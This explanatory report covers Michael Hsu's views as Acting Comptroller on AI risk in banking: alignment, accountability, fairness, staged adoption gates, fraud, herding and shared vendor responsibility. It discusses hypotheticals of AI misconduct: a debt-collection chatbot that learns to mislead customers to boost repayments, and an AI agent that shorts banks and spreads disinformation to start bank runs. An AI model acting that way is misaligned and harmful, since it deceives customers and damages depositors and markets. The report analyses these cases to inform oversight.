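# Michael Hsu's views on AI, accountability and financial stability as Acting Comptroller of the Currency

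## Who was Michael Hsu, and what did he first say about AI in banking?

Michael J. Hsu is an American bank regulator who ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) from May 10, 2021 to February 10, 2025. The OCC, a bureau of the US Treasury, charters national banks and federal savings associations, writes rules for them and examines how they manage risk. In November 2024, Hsu told the House Financial Services Committee that the OCC supervised more than 1,000 institutions (*Statement of Michael J. Hsu*, 2024). The vast majority had less than $1 billion in assets, and 54 had more than $10 billion. All the supervised institutions together held over $17 trillion, about two thirds of all US commercial bank assets.

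The agency exercises much of its influence through supervision rather than regulation. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, Hsu (2024) compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. Examiners talk to banks continually and mostly in confidence, and they press for better controls even where no specific rule requires them. So bankers listen to a Comptroller's speeches partly to learn what examiners may ask about next, and Hsu gave more than 40.

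Hsu's acting status did little to limit his legal powers. A Comptroller ordinarily needs Senate confirmation, but Title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Banks and Banking*, lets the Treasury Secretary appoint up to four deputy comptrollers and name one of them First Deputy. During a vacancy, a deputy holds the full powers and duties of the office. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, used this route to install Hsu. In American Banker's *Q&A*, a January 2025 interview, he recalled asking whether he would be keeping the seat warm or doing the job, and Yellen told him to do the job. His acting term became the longest in the agency's history, though the same provision made him easy to replace. Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent, used it to put Rodney Hood in his place, as the OCC announced in *Rodney E. Hood Announced as Acting Comptroller of the Currency* (2025).

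The Comptroller is also one of ten voting members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, and one of five directors of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. An acting Comptroller takes both seats during a vacancy, under the U.S. Code's provisions on the council and its separate provisions on the FDIC. Congress created the FSOC in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) reports that some observers thought gaps between agencies had kept regulators from responding effectively before the 2008 crisis. The council deals with financial stability risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system, as distinct from loss at one bank. The Comptroller therefore has to consider whether a bank can control its own models, as a bank supervisor, and also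 what happens if many banks' models go wrong together, as a member of the FSOC.

Before becoming Acting Comptroller, Hsu supervised very large financial institutions. He started as a staff attorney at the Federal Reserve in 2002 and later worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Treasury and the International Monetary Fund. At the Commission he supervised investment banks in the years before the 2008 crisis. He rejoined the Federal Reserve in 2010. The OCC's *Michael J. Hsu to Become Acting Comptroller of the Currency* (2021) records that he went on to lead the Federal Reserve's program for supervising the global systemically important banks that operate in the United States. Through that work he came into contact with Yellen, who then chaired the Federal Reserve.

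### The guidance he relied on

In 2023, Hsu relied on three existing pieces of supervisory guidance rather than proposing an AI rule. Agencies use such guidance to describe the practices their examiners expect to find. It does not bind banks as a regulation does, but examiners work from it.

The oldest piece, from April 2011, deals with model risk management, which is the testing, documentation and oversight that supervisors expect of banks that rely on quantitative models, such as a credit score or a forecast of loan losses. A model can contain errors, and people can use a sound model for something it does not fit, so someone other than its builder should check for both problems. The second piece, from October 2017, covers new, modified or expanded products. It starts with due diligence and approval before launch, followed by procedures for identifying and monitoring risks, a process for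 managing changes, and continuing review of performance.

On June 6, 2023, ten days before Hsu gave his first substantial speech on AI, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued joint guidance on third-party risk, the risk a bank takes on when it depends on outside firms. Its main point, as Hsu (2024) explained in his May *Statement of Michael J. Hsu* to the Senate Banking Committee, is that a bank must operate safely and lawfully whether it performs an activity itself or outsources it. Riskier relationships with outside firms need more oversight.

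A credit model that a bank buys from an AI vendor and launches as a new product falls under all three. But the model guidance works best when the people checking a model can say what it should do and see how it does it. Hsu's speech was largely about why learning systems make both harder.

### The speech of June 16, 2023

In May 2022 Kevin Greenfield, the OCC's deputy comptroller for operational risk policy, told a House task force that the agency was considering AI tools as part of an upgrade to its core supervision systems, according to Reg Report's *Use of AI under consideration by national bank regulator* (2022). Compliance Chief 360's *Deputy* reported that he also pressed banks at the hearing to strengthen their risk management when they used AI. Hsu had briefly raised the subject in an earlier speech on fairness. According to American Banker's *OCC's Hsu*, he singled out the risks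 of AI as one of three areas in the agency's work against discrimination, along with lending and property appraisals.

Hsu first discussed AI at length in *Tokenization and AI in Banking* (2023), a speech to the American Bankers Association's conference for risk and compliance officers. He gave it seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Half of the speech was about tokenization, the recording of real-world assets as digital tokens so that trades can settle faster. The other half was about AI. Hsu thought banks had so far been cautious with machine learning, which they used for customer chatbots, fraud detection and credit screening. He suspected that press reports of banks adopting generative AI were more speculation than reality, but he worried that fear of missing out might make banks less cautious.

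Hsu called alignment "the core challenge". Programmers write explicit instructions for ordinary software, but developers train AI systems and cannot fully predict their outputs. An AI system may therefore fail to do what its makers and users want, or act against their values. Hsu took the idea from AI research, citing a paper on alignment in deep learning by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, and OpenAI's remark that training an AI system is closer to training a dog than to ordinary programming.

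The idea of alignment shifts the emphasis of model risk to the gap between what a bank measures and what it wants. Suppose a bank trains a debt-collection chatbot to maximize repayments, and the chatbot learns that misleading customers increases them. The model performs very well by the bank's chosen measure, so a validator who checks only that measure will pass it. A good validator under the 2011 guidance might still catch the problem by asking whether the model suits its purpose, so the difference is one of degree, but "alignment" describes the failure more directly than "model error" does.

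Hsu then moved from alignment to accountability. He said that the more an AI system learns, the further it gets from its initial programming, and that this creates "opportunities for plausible deniability" when something goes wrong. (The phrase comes from an article by Robin Feldman and Kara Stein on AI governance in finance.) Taken literally, the premise about learning is too broad, because many systems stop learning once they are in use. The developer trains the model and fixes its parameters, and the bank runs it as delivered, so it does not move away from its initial programming. But a narrower version of the argument holds. Even in a fixed neural network, nobody wrote the rule that turned down a particular applicant, so from the first day the engineer can point to the data, the manager to the engineer, and the bank to the firm that sold the model.

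Vendors make this worse, because banks, like most companies, generally depend on outside firms to develop and support their AI. Hsu asked who, within a bank and among its vendors, is responsible for a system's performance, and who "can and should be held accountable" for harmful results. He left both questions for banks to answer as their AI projects grew. They were already partly answered in the third-party guidance, under which a bank that outsources work keeps its duties, so supervisors can hold the bank responsible. It was still unclear which person inside the bank answers for the system and whether the vendor bears any of the cost. A year later, Hsu proposed that AI companies share responsibility with the firms that use their models.

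### Fairness between groups

Hsu began with biased training data, recalling that Google's early photo-captioning software had attached racist labels to pictures. He then argued that even a system that ignored race completely in each individual decision would produce unfair outcomes between groups if the groups' baselines differed. Researchers had debated this "impossibility theorem" in criminal justice, and he told banks and regulators to prepare for the same debate.

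In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and 800 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay. The lender's model gives each applicant a high or a low score without knowing the group. In both groups, 90% of people with a high score and 40% of people with a low score would repay. The lender approves only applicants with high scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
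| Applicants who would repay | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| High scores, all approved | 800 | 400 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Good borrowers whom the lender approves | 720 of 800 (90%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Good borrowers whom the lender refuses | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |

The lender is fair by one standard, because it ignores group membership and approved borrowers are equally risky in both groups. It is unfair by another, because people in group B who would have repaid are four times as likely to be refused. To approve 90% of good borrowers in group B, as it does in group A, the lender would have to approve 450 of group B's 600 low scorers while still refusing everyone in group A with the same score. Defaults among group B's approved borrowers would rise from 10% to about 36%.

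Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general result of this kind in a 2016 paper that Hsu cited. A risk score cannot mean the same thing in both groups and also treat good risks alike across groups, and bad risks likewise, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Hsu's wording goes further than the theorem, which shows that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict but not that a color-blind lender's results are unfair. That judgment depends on the definition one prefers, and Hsu did not say which the OCC would choose. The conflict also arises without AI, for example when a loan officer uses a paper scorecard. It is sharper in lending because, as Hsu mentioned, money compounds. People who cannot get credit today may be poorer applicants tomorrow, so a lender's decisions can help preserve the gap in base rates that produced them.

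### Three principles

Hsu based his practical advice on a saying he liked, that better brakes let you safely drive a car faster. He gave banks three principles.

The first was to innovate in stages, starting with what the bank can control and expanding only when ready, then monitoring, adjusting and repeating. He connected this with the 2017 guidance on new products and spoke of "guardrails and gates", an idea he developed in 2024. The second was to build the brakes while building the engine, which meant giving risk and compliance staff a say from the start. He compared the alternative to a movie whose plot bankers already know, in which a product launches without input from those staff and becomes popular, problems appear, costs mount, and the bank finally calls them in to clean up. The third was to engage regulators early and often, and to ask for permission rather than forgiveness. He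 argued that in banking, regulatory approval stands in for public trust. He accepted that regulators had to do their part, and noted that the OCC had recently expanded its Office of Innovation into an Office of Financial Technology.

His evidence that moving fast ends badly in finance was derivatives before 2008 and the crypto collapse of 2022. These are real warnings, but he picked them because they ended badly, and neither involved AI. The principles also fit some of his worries better than others. Staging helps with alignment if a system's faults appear while it is still small, when they are easy to correct. It does much less for fairness between groups, because the lender in the table works as designed at every stage and monitoring can't determine which definition of fairness the bank should adopt.

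### What he said afterwards

Hsu's main AI speech of 2024, to an FSOC conference in June, was about financial stability. His other remarks that year were shorter and somewhat warmer towards the technology. According to Dodd Frank Update (2024), he told the Consumer Bankers Association's conference that AI and machine learning could be a source of strength for managing compliance risk. He also repeated the point about the impossibility theorem there. According to the OCC's annual report (2024), he said in *Elevating Fairness, 2024*, an April 4 speech to community groups, that AI could reduce bias in credit in ways people had found hard to achieve without it, but could also perpetuate the bias in its data. He wanted banks to check credit models for fair-lending effects during development and validation, and to keep checking them in use.

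His Senate testimony in May devoted one paragraph to AI. Its only news was that the OCC was starting to see "a notable increase" in generative AI pilots at some of the larger banks it supervised. Eleven months earlier he had attributed such reports largely to speculation. Elsewhere in the testimony he noted that many community banks may lack the expertise and scale that AI requires. His November testimony to the House committee barely mentioned AI. He said that AI adoption made secure cloud computing especially important, and he included AI in a list of subjects he had spoken on. His *Oral Statement Before the Committee on Financial Services* (2024) repeated the line about brakes but did not mention AI.

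In his November testimony, Hsu applied his concern with accountability to a case that did not involve AI. He told the committee that the digitalization of banking had "diffused accountability" between banks and the technology firms they work with. His example was Synapse, a company that sat between about 100 consumer-facing financial apps and a handful of banks. When it went bankrupt in 2024, many of the apps' customers could not get at their money. The worry about vendors in his 2023 speech is part of this wider complaint about chains of firms in which each firm can blame the next.

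Hsu said little about the OCC's own use of AI. The agency held an internal forum on the technology in 2024. That September, he listed an agency-wide initiative "focused on generative AI pilots" among the changes meant to make supervisors more agile, but he did not say what the pilots did.

In January 2025, a few weeks before Hsu left office, American Banker asked him whether he was optimistic or pessimistic about AI's growing influence in banking. He described himself as an optimist with "healthy paranoia". He was "quite optimistic" about what AI could do but also "really scared" of it, and he thought managing its ill effects deserved a lot of attention. He mentioned only one specific effect, in his previous answer about the financial press, when he said AI would make it much harder for people to know which information to trust.

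## How did he think AI could endanger the financial system?

Hsu set out his fears for financial stability on June 6, 2024, at a two-day conference that the FSOC held with the Brookings Institution. He spoke by livestream and released longer written remarks, according to the OCC's *Acting Comptroller Discusses Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2024). In those remarks, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024) sorted the dangers by how people use the technology. He called AI a tool when a bank uses it to work better or faster, and a weapon when someone uses it to steal, disrupt or deceive. Tools become dangerous when banks adopt them faster than they build controls, so banks need to pace themselves. Pacing their own adoption does not protect banks from criminals, so they also need defenses.

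### Adoption ahead of controls

Hsu expected the danger from AI tools to build up in a familiar pattern. A bank starts a careful project, rivals rush out their own versions, and soon everyone is competing for revenue and market share while promising to deal with the risks later. Problems then grow unnoticed until banks are forced to confront them. He thought it extremely hard to tell during such a race when a useful tool has become dangerous, because the pressure to keep up overwhelms people's judgment.

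As in his 2023 speech, Hsu's precedents were derivatives before 2008 and crypto before 2022, but this time he gave more detail. For derivatives, he cited a 2007 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Trading in derivatives that firms negotiate directly with each other grew so fast between 2002 and 2005 that dealers, who confirmed many trades by hand, fell far behind on the paperwork, and errors could go unnoticed in the backlog. Firms held back from fixes that might have slowed trading, partly because they feared losing business. For crypto, he pointed to firms such as FTX, an exchange whose founder said it had not seen risk as a "core business driver", and to losses of nearly $2 trillion.

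Both cases fit the mechanism, but neither shows it causing a financial crisis. The backlog was an operational problem that the industry dealt with successfully, according to the GAO's title, a year before the worst of the 2008 crisis. Hsu noted in 2023 that little of the damage from crypto reached traditional banks. He counted one resulting bank failure, Silvergate, which liquidated itself. So the crypto collapse is good evidence that careless growth ruins firms and their customers, but weaker evidence that it threatens financial stability. AI could be a greater threat to stability than crypto, since banks are putting it into their own operations.

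### Three phases and two gates

Hsu's answer was to decide where to pause before competition begins, which develops the 2023 principle of innovating in stages. He modeled the stages on electronic trading. Computers first gave human traders information, then helped them trade faster and use more complex strategies, and finally traded on their own under instructions that programmers had written. Each stage needed stronger controls. For example, a set of fast algorithms can cause a flash crash, which a trader watching prices on a screen can't easily do. In a flash crash, prices plunge suddenly and may recover within minutes.

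Hsu saw AI moving along the same path, from an input that informs human decisions, to a co-pilot that helps humans act, to an agent that acts on their behalf. He said the harm from weak controls rises steeply from one phase to the next. He wanted a gate between phases, where a bank would pause until it had proper controls and had settled who was accountable. He called the phases conceptual and said banks should also consider whether customers deal with the system directly and whether a critical operation depends on it.

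The analogy with trading somewhat understates the risk. People write the rules a trading algorithm follows, so a firm can read them after a crash. But an AI agent's behavior comes from training, so a bank may not be able to find the fault even after something goes wrong. That is a reason to make the last gate stricter for AI agents than it was for trading.

The following example of a gate is invented, because Hsu did not work through one. In it, a bank uses AI to handle customers who dispute a card charge.

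| Phase | What the AI does | Who settles the dispute | Conditions for moving to the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Summarizes the file and estimates the chance of fraud | A clerk, who also reads the file | Its estimates agree with experienced staff on closed cases; error rates are similar across groups of customers; a named manager answers for results |
| Co-pilot | Recommends a ruling and drafts the letter | A clerk, who approves or changes the draft | Clerks catch most of the wrong drafts that testers plant; the vendor announces model changes in advance; the bank can return to manual work the same day |
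| Agent | Rules on the claim, moves the money and sends the letter | The AI, up to a dollar limit | No further phase, but staff recheck a random sample and customers can ask for a person to review a refusal |

Suppose the bank gets 10,000 disputes a month and the AI gets 300 of them wrong. In the input phase, clerks read the files themselves and catch 80% of the mistakes, which leaves 60. In the co-pilot phase, they work faster, begin to trust the drafts and catch only half, which leaves 150. In the agent phase, all 300 reach customers. The number of wrong rulings has risen fivefold even though the model is no worse. The second gate has to test the clerks as well as the model, because a bank that measured only the model's accuracy would see no change and open the gate.

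If a rival skips the second gate and starts refunding customers within minutes, a bank's managers will, by Hsu's own account, face pressure that overwhelms their judgment, and they can move the gate because they set it. According to his GAO source, dealers had fixes available but were afraid to adopt them alone, and the backlog came down only after regulators acted jointly. That supports having supervisors enforce gates at many banks at once more than having each bank run its own. Hsu proposed no common gate and no penalty for opening a gate too early. Even a common gate at OCC-supervised banks would not cover rivals that the agency does not supervise.

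Hsu did offer one reason caution might help companies attract customers. A survey by Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, found that many customers, especially younger ones, welcomed extra steps that protect their digital identity. Hsu inferred that trusted platforms would win and keep customers better than seamless ones. If so, competition would discourage some of the haste he feared. But customers can't see whether a bank has tested its dispute software, as they can see an identity check, so they have little way to reward a bank for that testing.

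### Fraud and cyberattacks

Hsu's top concern about AI as a weapon was fraud. Criminals could now clone a voice cheaply and well enough to fool relatives and biometric systems. In his most expensive example, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake (an AI-generated likeness) of the company's chief financial officer. Hsu thought such losses had mostly been manageable so far, but he expected them to grow. He worried more that fraud would make people distrust banking and payments in general.

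The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its figures for 2025. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* gives $893 million in losses from 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, out of $20.877 billion in losses from just over a million internet crime complaints. Complaints mentioning AI made up about 2% of the total and 4% of the losses, and their average loss was about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams ($632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*), not from impostors ordering companies to pay.

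These numbers are probably too low, as the FBI acknowledged, because a victim has to notice the AI and then report it. Fraud of all kinds is underreported. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported US scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Total losses in the FBI's count rose 26% in 2025, which fits Hsu's forecast, but there is no AI figure for earlier years, so nobody can say how much of the rise AI caused.

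Even so, $893 million is about 0.005% of the $17 trillion in assets at the banks Hsu supervised. Direct losses of that size are terrible for the victims but don't threaten the financial system, whoever ends up paying them. His argument that fraud is a stability risk therefore depends on fraud causing distrust, and fraud totals don't measure whether people are abandoning payment systems they used to rely on.

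Hsu also expected AI-written code to make ransomware attacks larger and more frequent, and foreign governments to try harder to disrupt critical infrastructure. He admitted that the knock-on effects were hard to foresee, and urged banks to invest in operational resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack or recover from one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* lists ransomware and data breaches among the costliest crimes of 2025, but the $893 million is for AI-enabled fraud, so the fraud figures don't show whether he was right.

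In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) later modeled how an attack could spread among many AI agents that share one underlying model. An attacker who finds a weakness in that model can use the same attack on every agent, so the potential gain grows with the number of agents while the cost may stay the same. Each firm also spends too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to other firms. The argument is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, but it explains why an attack on one bank might become a problem for the whole financial system, which Hsu left vague.

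### Fake news and the bank-run scenario

In both speeches, Hsu's example of disinformation was from May 2023, when a fake Bloomberg account on Twitter posted an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon. Other accounts, including Russian state-sponsored media, spread the image, and US stocks dipped briefly before it was clear that it was fake. Stock prices can recover in minutes once the truth is out, but a bank that has paid out its deposits is much worse off, because disproving the rumor doesn't bring the money back.

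Hsu then described what he called the nightmare scenario for financial stability, in which a firm tells an AI agent to maximize stock returns. The agent studies market history and finds that the worst crashes are associated with bank runs, that runs are associated with prominent bad news about a bank, and that bad news spreads easily through viral posts. So it shorts several banks' shares, betting that they will fall, and spreads information to start runs on those banks. Hsu compared this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and found his own version "uncomfortably plausible".

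Nobody in Hsu's scenario wants a bank run. The agent turns the firm's tool into a weapon because its goal was badly chosen, which is the alignment problem from his 2023 speech. Hsu classed the scenario under weapons, but the best protection is the one he recommended for tools. The agent needs permission both to trade and to publish, and a firm could refuse one of these at the gate before the agent phase. However, there might be no such gate, because Hsu was advising banks and the agent could just as well belong to a hedge fund.

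The scenario also assumes that posts can start a run, but the fact that bad news and runs occur together does not show that they can. A British study in February 2025 tried to estimate the effect. The firms Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications used generative AI to make false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that money in banks was unsafe (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Tech Monitor reports that they showed the material to 500 UK residents, of whom 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that the study used these responses to estimate that £10 of social media advertising could shift as much as £1 million of deposits.

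The estimate deserves little weight. Nobody in the poll moved any money, and people who have just read an alarming story may overstate what they would do, especially once their bank or a newspaper has denied the story. The researchers projected that 1,000 advertisements would prompt at least 405 people to act, which is more than the 336 in 1,000 who called themselves extremely likely to. They also assumed, in effect, that people scrolling past an advertisement would react like poll respondents who had been asked to look at it.

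*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) used language models to play the depositors in a simulation of the March 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank. In the simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew their money, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. The panic spread to First Republic, which lost 40% and failed, while a simulated regional bank lost 6% and survived. This resembles what happened in 2023, but the models' training data probably included accounts of those failures. More generally, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models behaved differently from people on most tasks in experimental markets, and cautioned against using them in place of human participants. Hsu's last step, from viral posts to a run by real depositors, is therefore still a guess, though the fake Pentagon image makes it a reasonable worry.

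### Do firms with the same AI act alike?

Hsu warned that firms may rush into AI because their rivals are doing so. People in this debate call that "herding", but they also use the word for firms trading alike because they rely on the same models and data. Hsu did not warn in either of his two AI speeches that firms with the same models will act alike. He came closest when he mentioned flash crashes, which he used to make a point about controls.

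The warning about shared models came from other speakers at the 2024 conference. According to Brookings' *AI and financial stability*, Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, said that if everybody relies on the same data and a few algorithms, everyone will be "acting in lockstep". She compared this to the herd behavior before 2008. Yellen (2024) made a related point in *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* about the links that emerge when many firms use the same data and models, and said that having only a few vendors could itself be a risk.

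Some early evidence seemed reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models a task that two other economists had given to 32 financial professionals. Participants trade an asset whose value is either high or low. Each gets a private hint about the value and can see what earlier traders did, so a trader herds by ignoring the hint and following the crowd. On average across the four models, they acted on their own hint in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models let earlier trades override the hint in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the crowd.

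Very few of the models' responses were rational when Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad. Instructions on how to maximize profit also made the models more willing to follow the crowd when that was profitable, and a trading firm would probably give such instructions. In a discussion of the paper, also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu (2025) noted that almost all the information a real AI trader has is public, so it is unclear what would count as its private hint. Liu also pointed out that the human results date from before 2009.

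Most importantly, the experiment does not address Allen's worry about shared models, which Hansen and Lee said were outside their scope. Traders can make the same trade without watching one another. If a thousand copies of one model all sell in response to the same news, none of them is herding by the experiment's definition.

A more recent experiment comes closer to this. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 AI agents $100,000 each in pretend money and let them trade at live US market prices for seven trading days in October 2026. The agents came from four model families. Within each family, one group of ten worked in isolation and four other groups could read each other's messages or notes. Communication increased the overlap between portfolios in two families. Excluding a fund that tracks the whole market, pairs of DeepSeek agents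 held an average of 14% of their money in common in the isolated group, compared with 30% to 40% in the groups that communicated.

Isolated agents converged too, sometimes completely. All 50 agents running on Anthropic's Opus model bought shares in the chipmaker TSM, with or without messages from others, and 46 of them did so on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. Fayaz and colleagues also varied the order in which agents started each morning, so that chance decided who saw a fresh post. Agents that saw one were more likely to copy its wording, but it had no detectable effect on their trades that morning. The evidence is limited because there was only one group for each combination of model and type of communication. Pretend trades also don't move prices, so the experiment could not show falling prices leading to more selling. But it does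 show that cutting off communication is not enough to make AI traders independent.

Buying models from different vendors may not be enough either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven language models in 64 market scenarios and measured how similar their trades were after removing the part that responded to mispricing. More capable models traded more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

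If N forecasters have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 under this formula. At that correlation, a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

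Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for harm. When agents share a model, part of the risk remains no matter how many agents there are, and they conclude that only limiting the dependence in advance can reduce it. For irreversible harm, they assume that review can't stop the action in time, and their pessimism about monitoring partly follows from this. But shared dependence is still a real difficulty for Hsu's gates. In the card-dispute example, each bank learns its own system's error rate from testing, but not whether fifty other banks have bought the same model and will make the same mistakes on the same day.

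## Why did he want AI companies to share responsibility with banks?

Fifty banks that buy the same faulty model can each test it, but only its developer can retrain it. In the last part of his June 2024 speech, Hsu argued that AI companies should carry some of the responsibility for failures. He thought AI made it easier to disclaim blame than any other technology in recent memory, which extended his 2023 point about plausible deniability. The argument runs as follows:

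1. Accountability works best when the people who answer for an outcome are the ones most able to change it.
2. The companies most able to change what an AI system does, those that run the underlying models, bear little responsibility for the results.
3. Contracts and lawsuits alone will not correct this.
4. So a common framework should divide the duties between AI companies and the firms that use their models.

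Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a flaw in one vendor's model costs each of 200 banks $50,000 a year in refunds, or $10 million in all. Working around the flaw would cost a bank $80,000 a year, more than the refunds, so none of them does it. The vendor could fix the flaw for $2 million, but it doesn't pay the refunds, so its only reason to act is the fear of losing customers. If it had to pay half the refunds, the $2 million fix would save it $5 million a year. The banks could also pay for the fix themselves at $10,000 each, but every bank would rather let the others pay. This is one reason separate contracts might fail, though Hsu didn't give it.

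The reasoning holds for flaws that the vendor can fix much more cheaply than its customers can. Hsu's two examples are weak evidence that most AI failures come from such flaws.

### The Air Canada chatbot

On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, whose rules did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

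Hsu thought the result was obvious and found the airline's reasoning more interesting. He said the company believed its chatbot was more like a "separate legal entity" than like a web page or an employee. But that phrase was Rivers's description of what the airline's argument implied. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, that defense would also cover human staff, so it isn't good evidence that managers think about chatbots differently from employees.

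Hsu then said that Air Canada's ability to fix the chatbot "pales in comparison" to that of the AI platform running the large language model behind it. The decision mentions neither a language model nor an outside platform. Rivers noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, suggests that the chatbot may have given scripted replies to keywords, in which case the script could have been wrong or out of date. An Air Canada spokesperson said the chatbot was developed before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*.

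Hsu also dated the conversation to November 2023, a year too late. It took place in November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot could still have used an older kind of machine learning, since the airline had talked publicly about investing in AI for customer service, according to downes.ca. But nothing in the case supports the claim that an outside company was better able to fix the chatbot. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline had to pay and could apparently also fix the problem, which is how Hsu thought accountability should work.

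### The credit model

Hsu's other example came from a bank's chief executive, whose team had tested AI on applicants the bank had refused a credit card under its standard methods. The team found that the bank could safely lend to a significant portion of them, but the team could not easily explain the AI's decisions. Hsu asked how applicants the AI also rejected could trust that it had been fair. He worried that the appeal of lending to more people would distract from such questions.

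Everyone in the test had already been refused, so the AI could only add approvals. Anyone it also refused would be no worse off, but might have a fair complaint if it had approved someone much like them. They would also be entitled to specific and accurate reasons, which, as Hsu noted, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders in 2023 they must give even if their model is opaque.

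So the law already made the lender responsible. Hsu didn't mention a vendor, and the bank may have built the model itself. But if the bank had bought a closed model, it would have needed the vendor's help to find the reasons. The example therefore supports requiring vendors to disclose how their models work more than it supports making them share losses.

### The cloud model and the AI stack

Hsu turned to cloud computing for a way to divide duties. When companies first moved their systems to the cloud, they were often unsure who was liable for a breach, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). The industry responded with the shared responsibility model, which divides operating, maintenance and security duties between provider and customer according to the service bought.

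A bank that rents infrastructure from a cloud provider gets computers, storage and networks, and is responsible for everything it installs on them, including the operating system. If it rents a platform, the provider also runs the operating system and the development tools, and the bank is responsible for the application it builds. If it buys finished software, the provider runs the application too, and the bank is responsible only for its data, its settings and who can log in. If an attacker gets in through an unpatched flaw in the operating system, the bank is therefore at fault in the first arrangement and the provider in the other two.

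Hsu proposed a similar division for what he called the AI stack, which has infrastructure, model and application layers. He said the framework could be used only after people agreed on what each layer includes and on the types of arrangement with outside firms.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what an overdraft costs, and it says $15 when the fee is $35. The bank built the chatbot on a vendor's platform, using a rented language model, the bank's own written instructions and bank documents that the model can search.

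| Source of the fault | What happened | How the bank could tell | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's documents | The chatbot found last year's fee schedule and repeated it | The log shows the old schedule | The bank |
| The bank's instructions | They told the chatbot to quote student fees unless the customer named another account | The answer becomes correct when the bank rewrites them | The bank |
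| The model | It had the right schedule and clear instructions, and still wrote $15 | The error recurs in tests, and another model answers correctly from the same material | The model's developer, at least in part |

The cloud analogy works well for the documents and the instructions. The bank controls both, and it is possible to tell from a log which one failed. If the bank and the vendor knew this in advance, they would avoid a dispute.

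Responsibility for model faults is harder to assign. The answer a customer gets depends on the model, the documents and the instructions together, and slightly different wording from the customer might have produced the right fee. A model that answers 99.5% of fee questions correctly will still get 1,000 of every 200,000 wrong, and its developer can reply that it never promised perfection. The bank could prevent nearly all of those mistakes by having ordinary software, rather than the model, insert the fee from a database. So even when the model is at fault, the bank may be best able to protect the customer. The developer is better placed to document the model's known weaknesses and to warn banks before changing it.

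### A detailed framework from 2026

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has since published a much more detailed division of duties. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) has five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model provider. It aims to make exactly one party accountable for each component. Its listed contributors and reviewers include employees of Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic, but none is listed as working for a bank.

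In the overdraft case, if the bank rented infrastructure, CoSAI would make it responsible for both the instructions and the documents. If it rented a platform, it would still be responsible for the instructions but would share responsibility for the documents. If it bought a finished chatbot, the application's developer would be responsible for both. The shared responsibility is hard to reconcile with the aim of having one accountable party. Making the developer responsible for a bank's fee schedule is also odd, because only the bank knows when its fees change, and elsewhere the framework leaves data governance to the customer.

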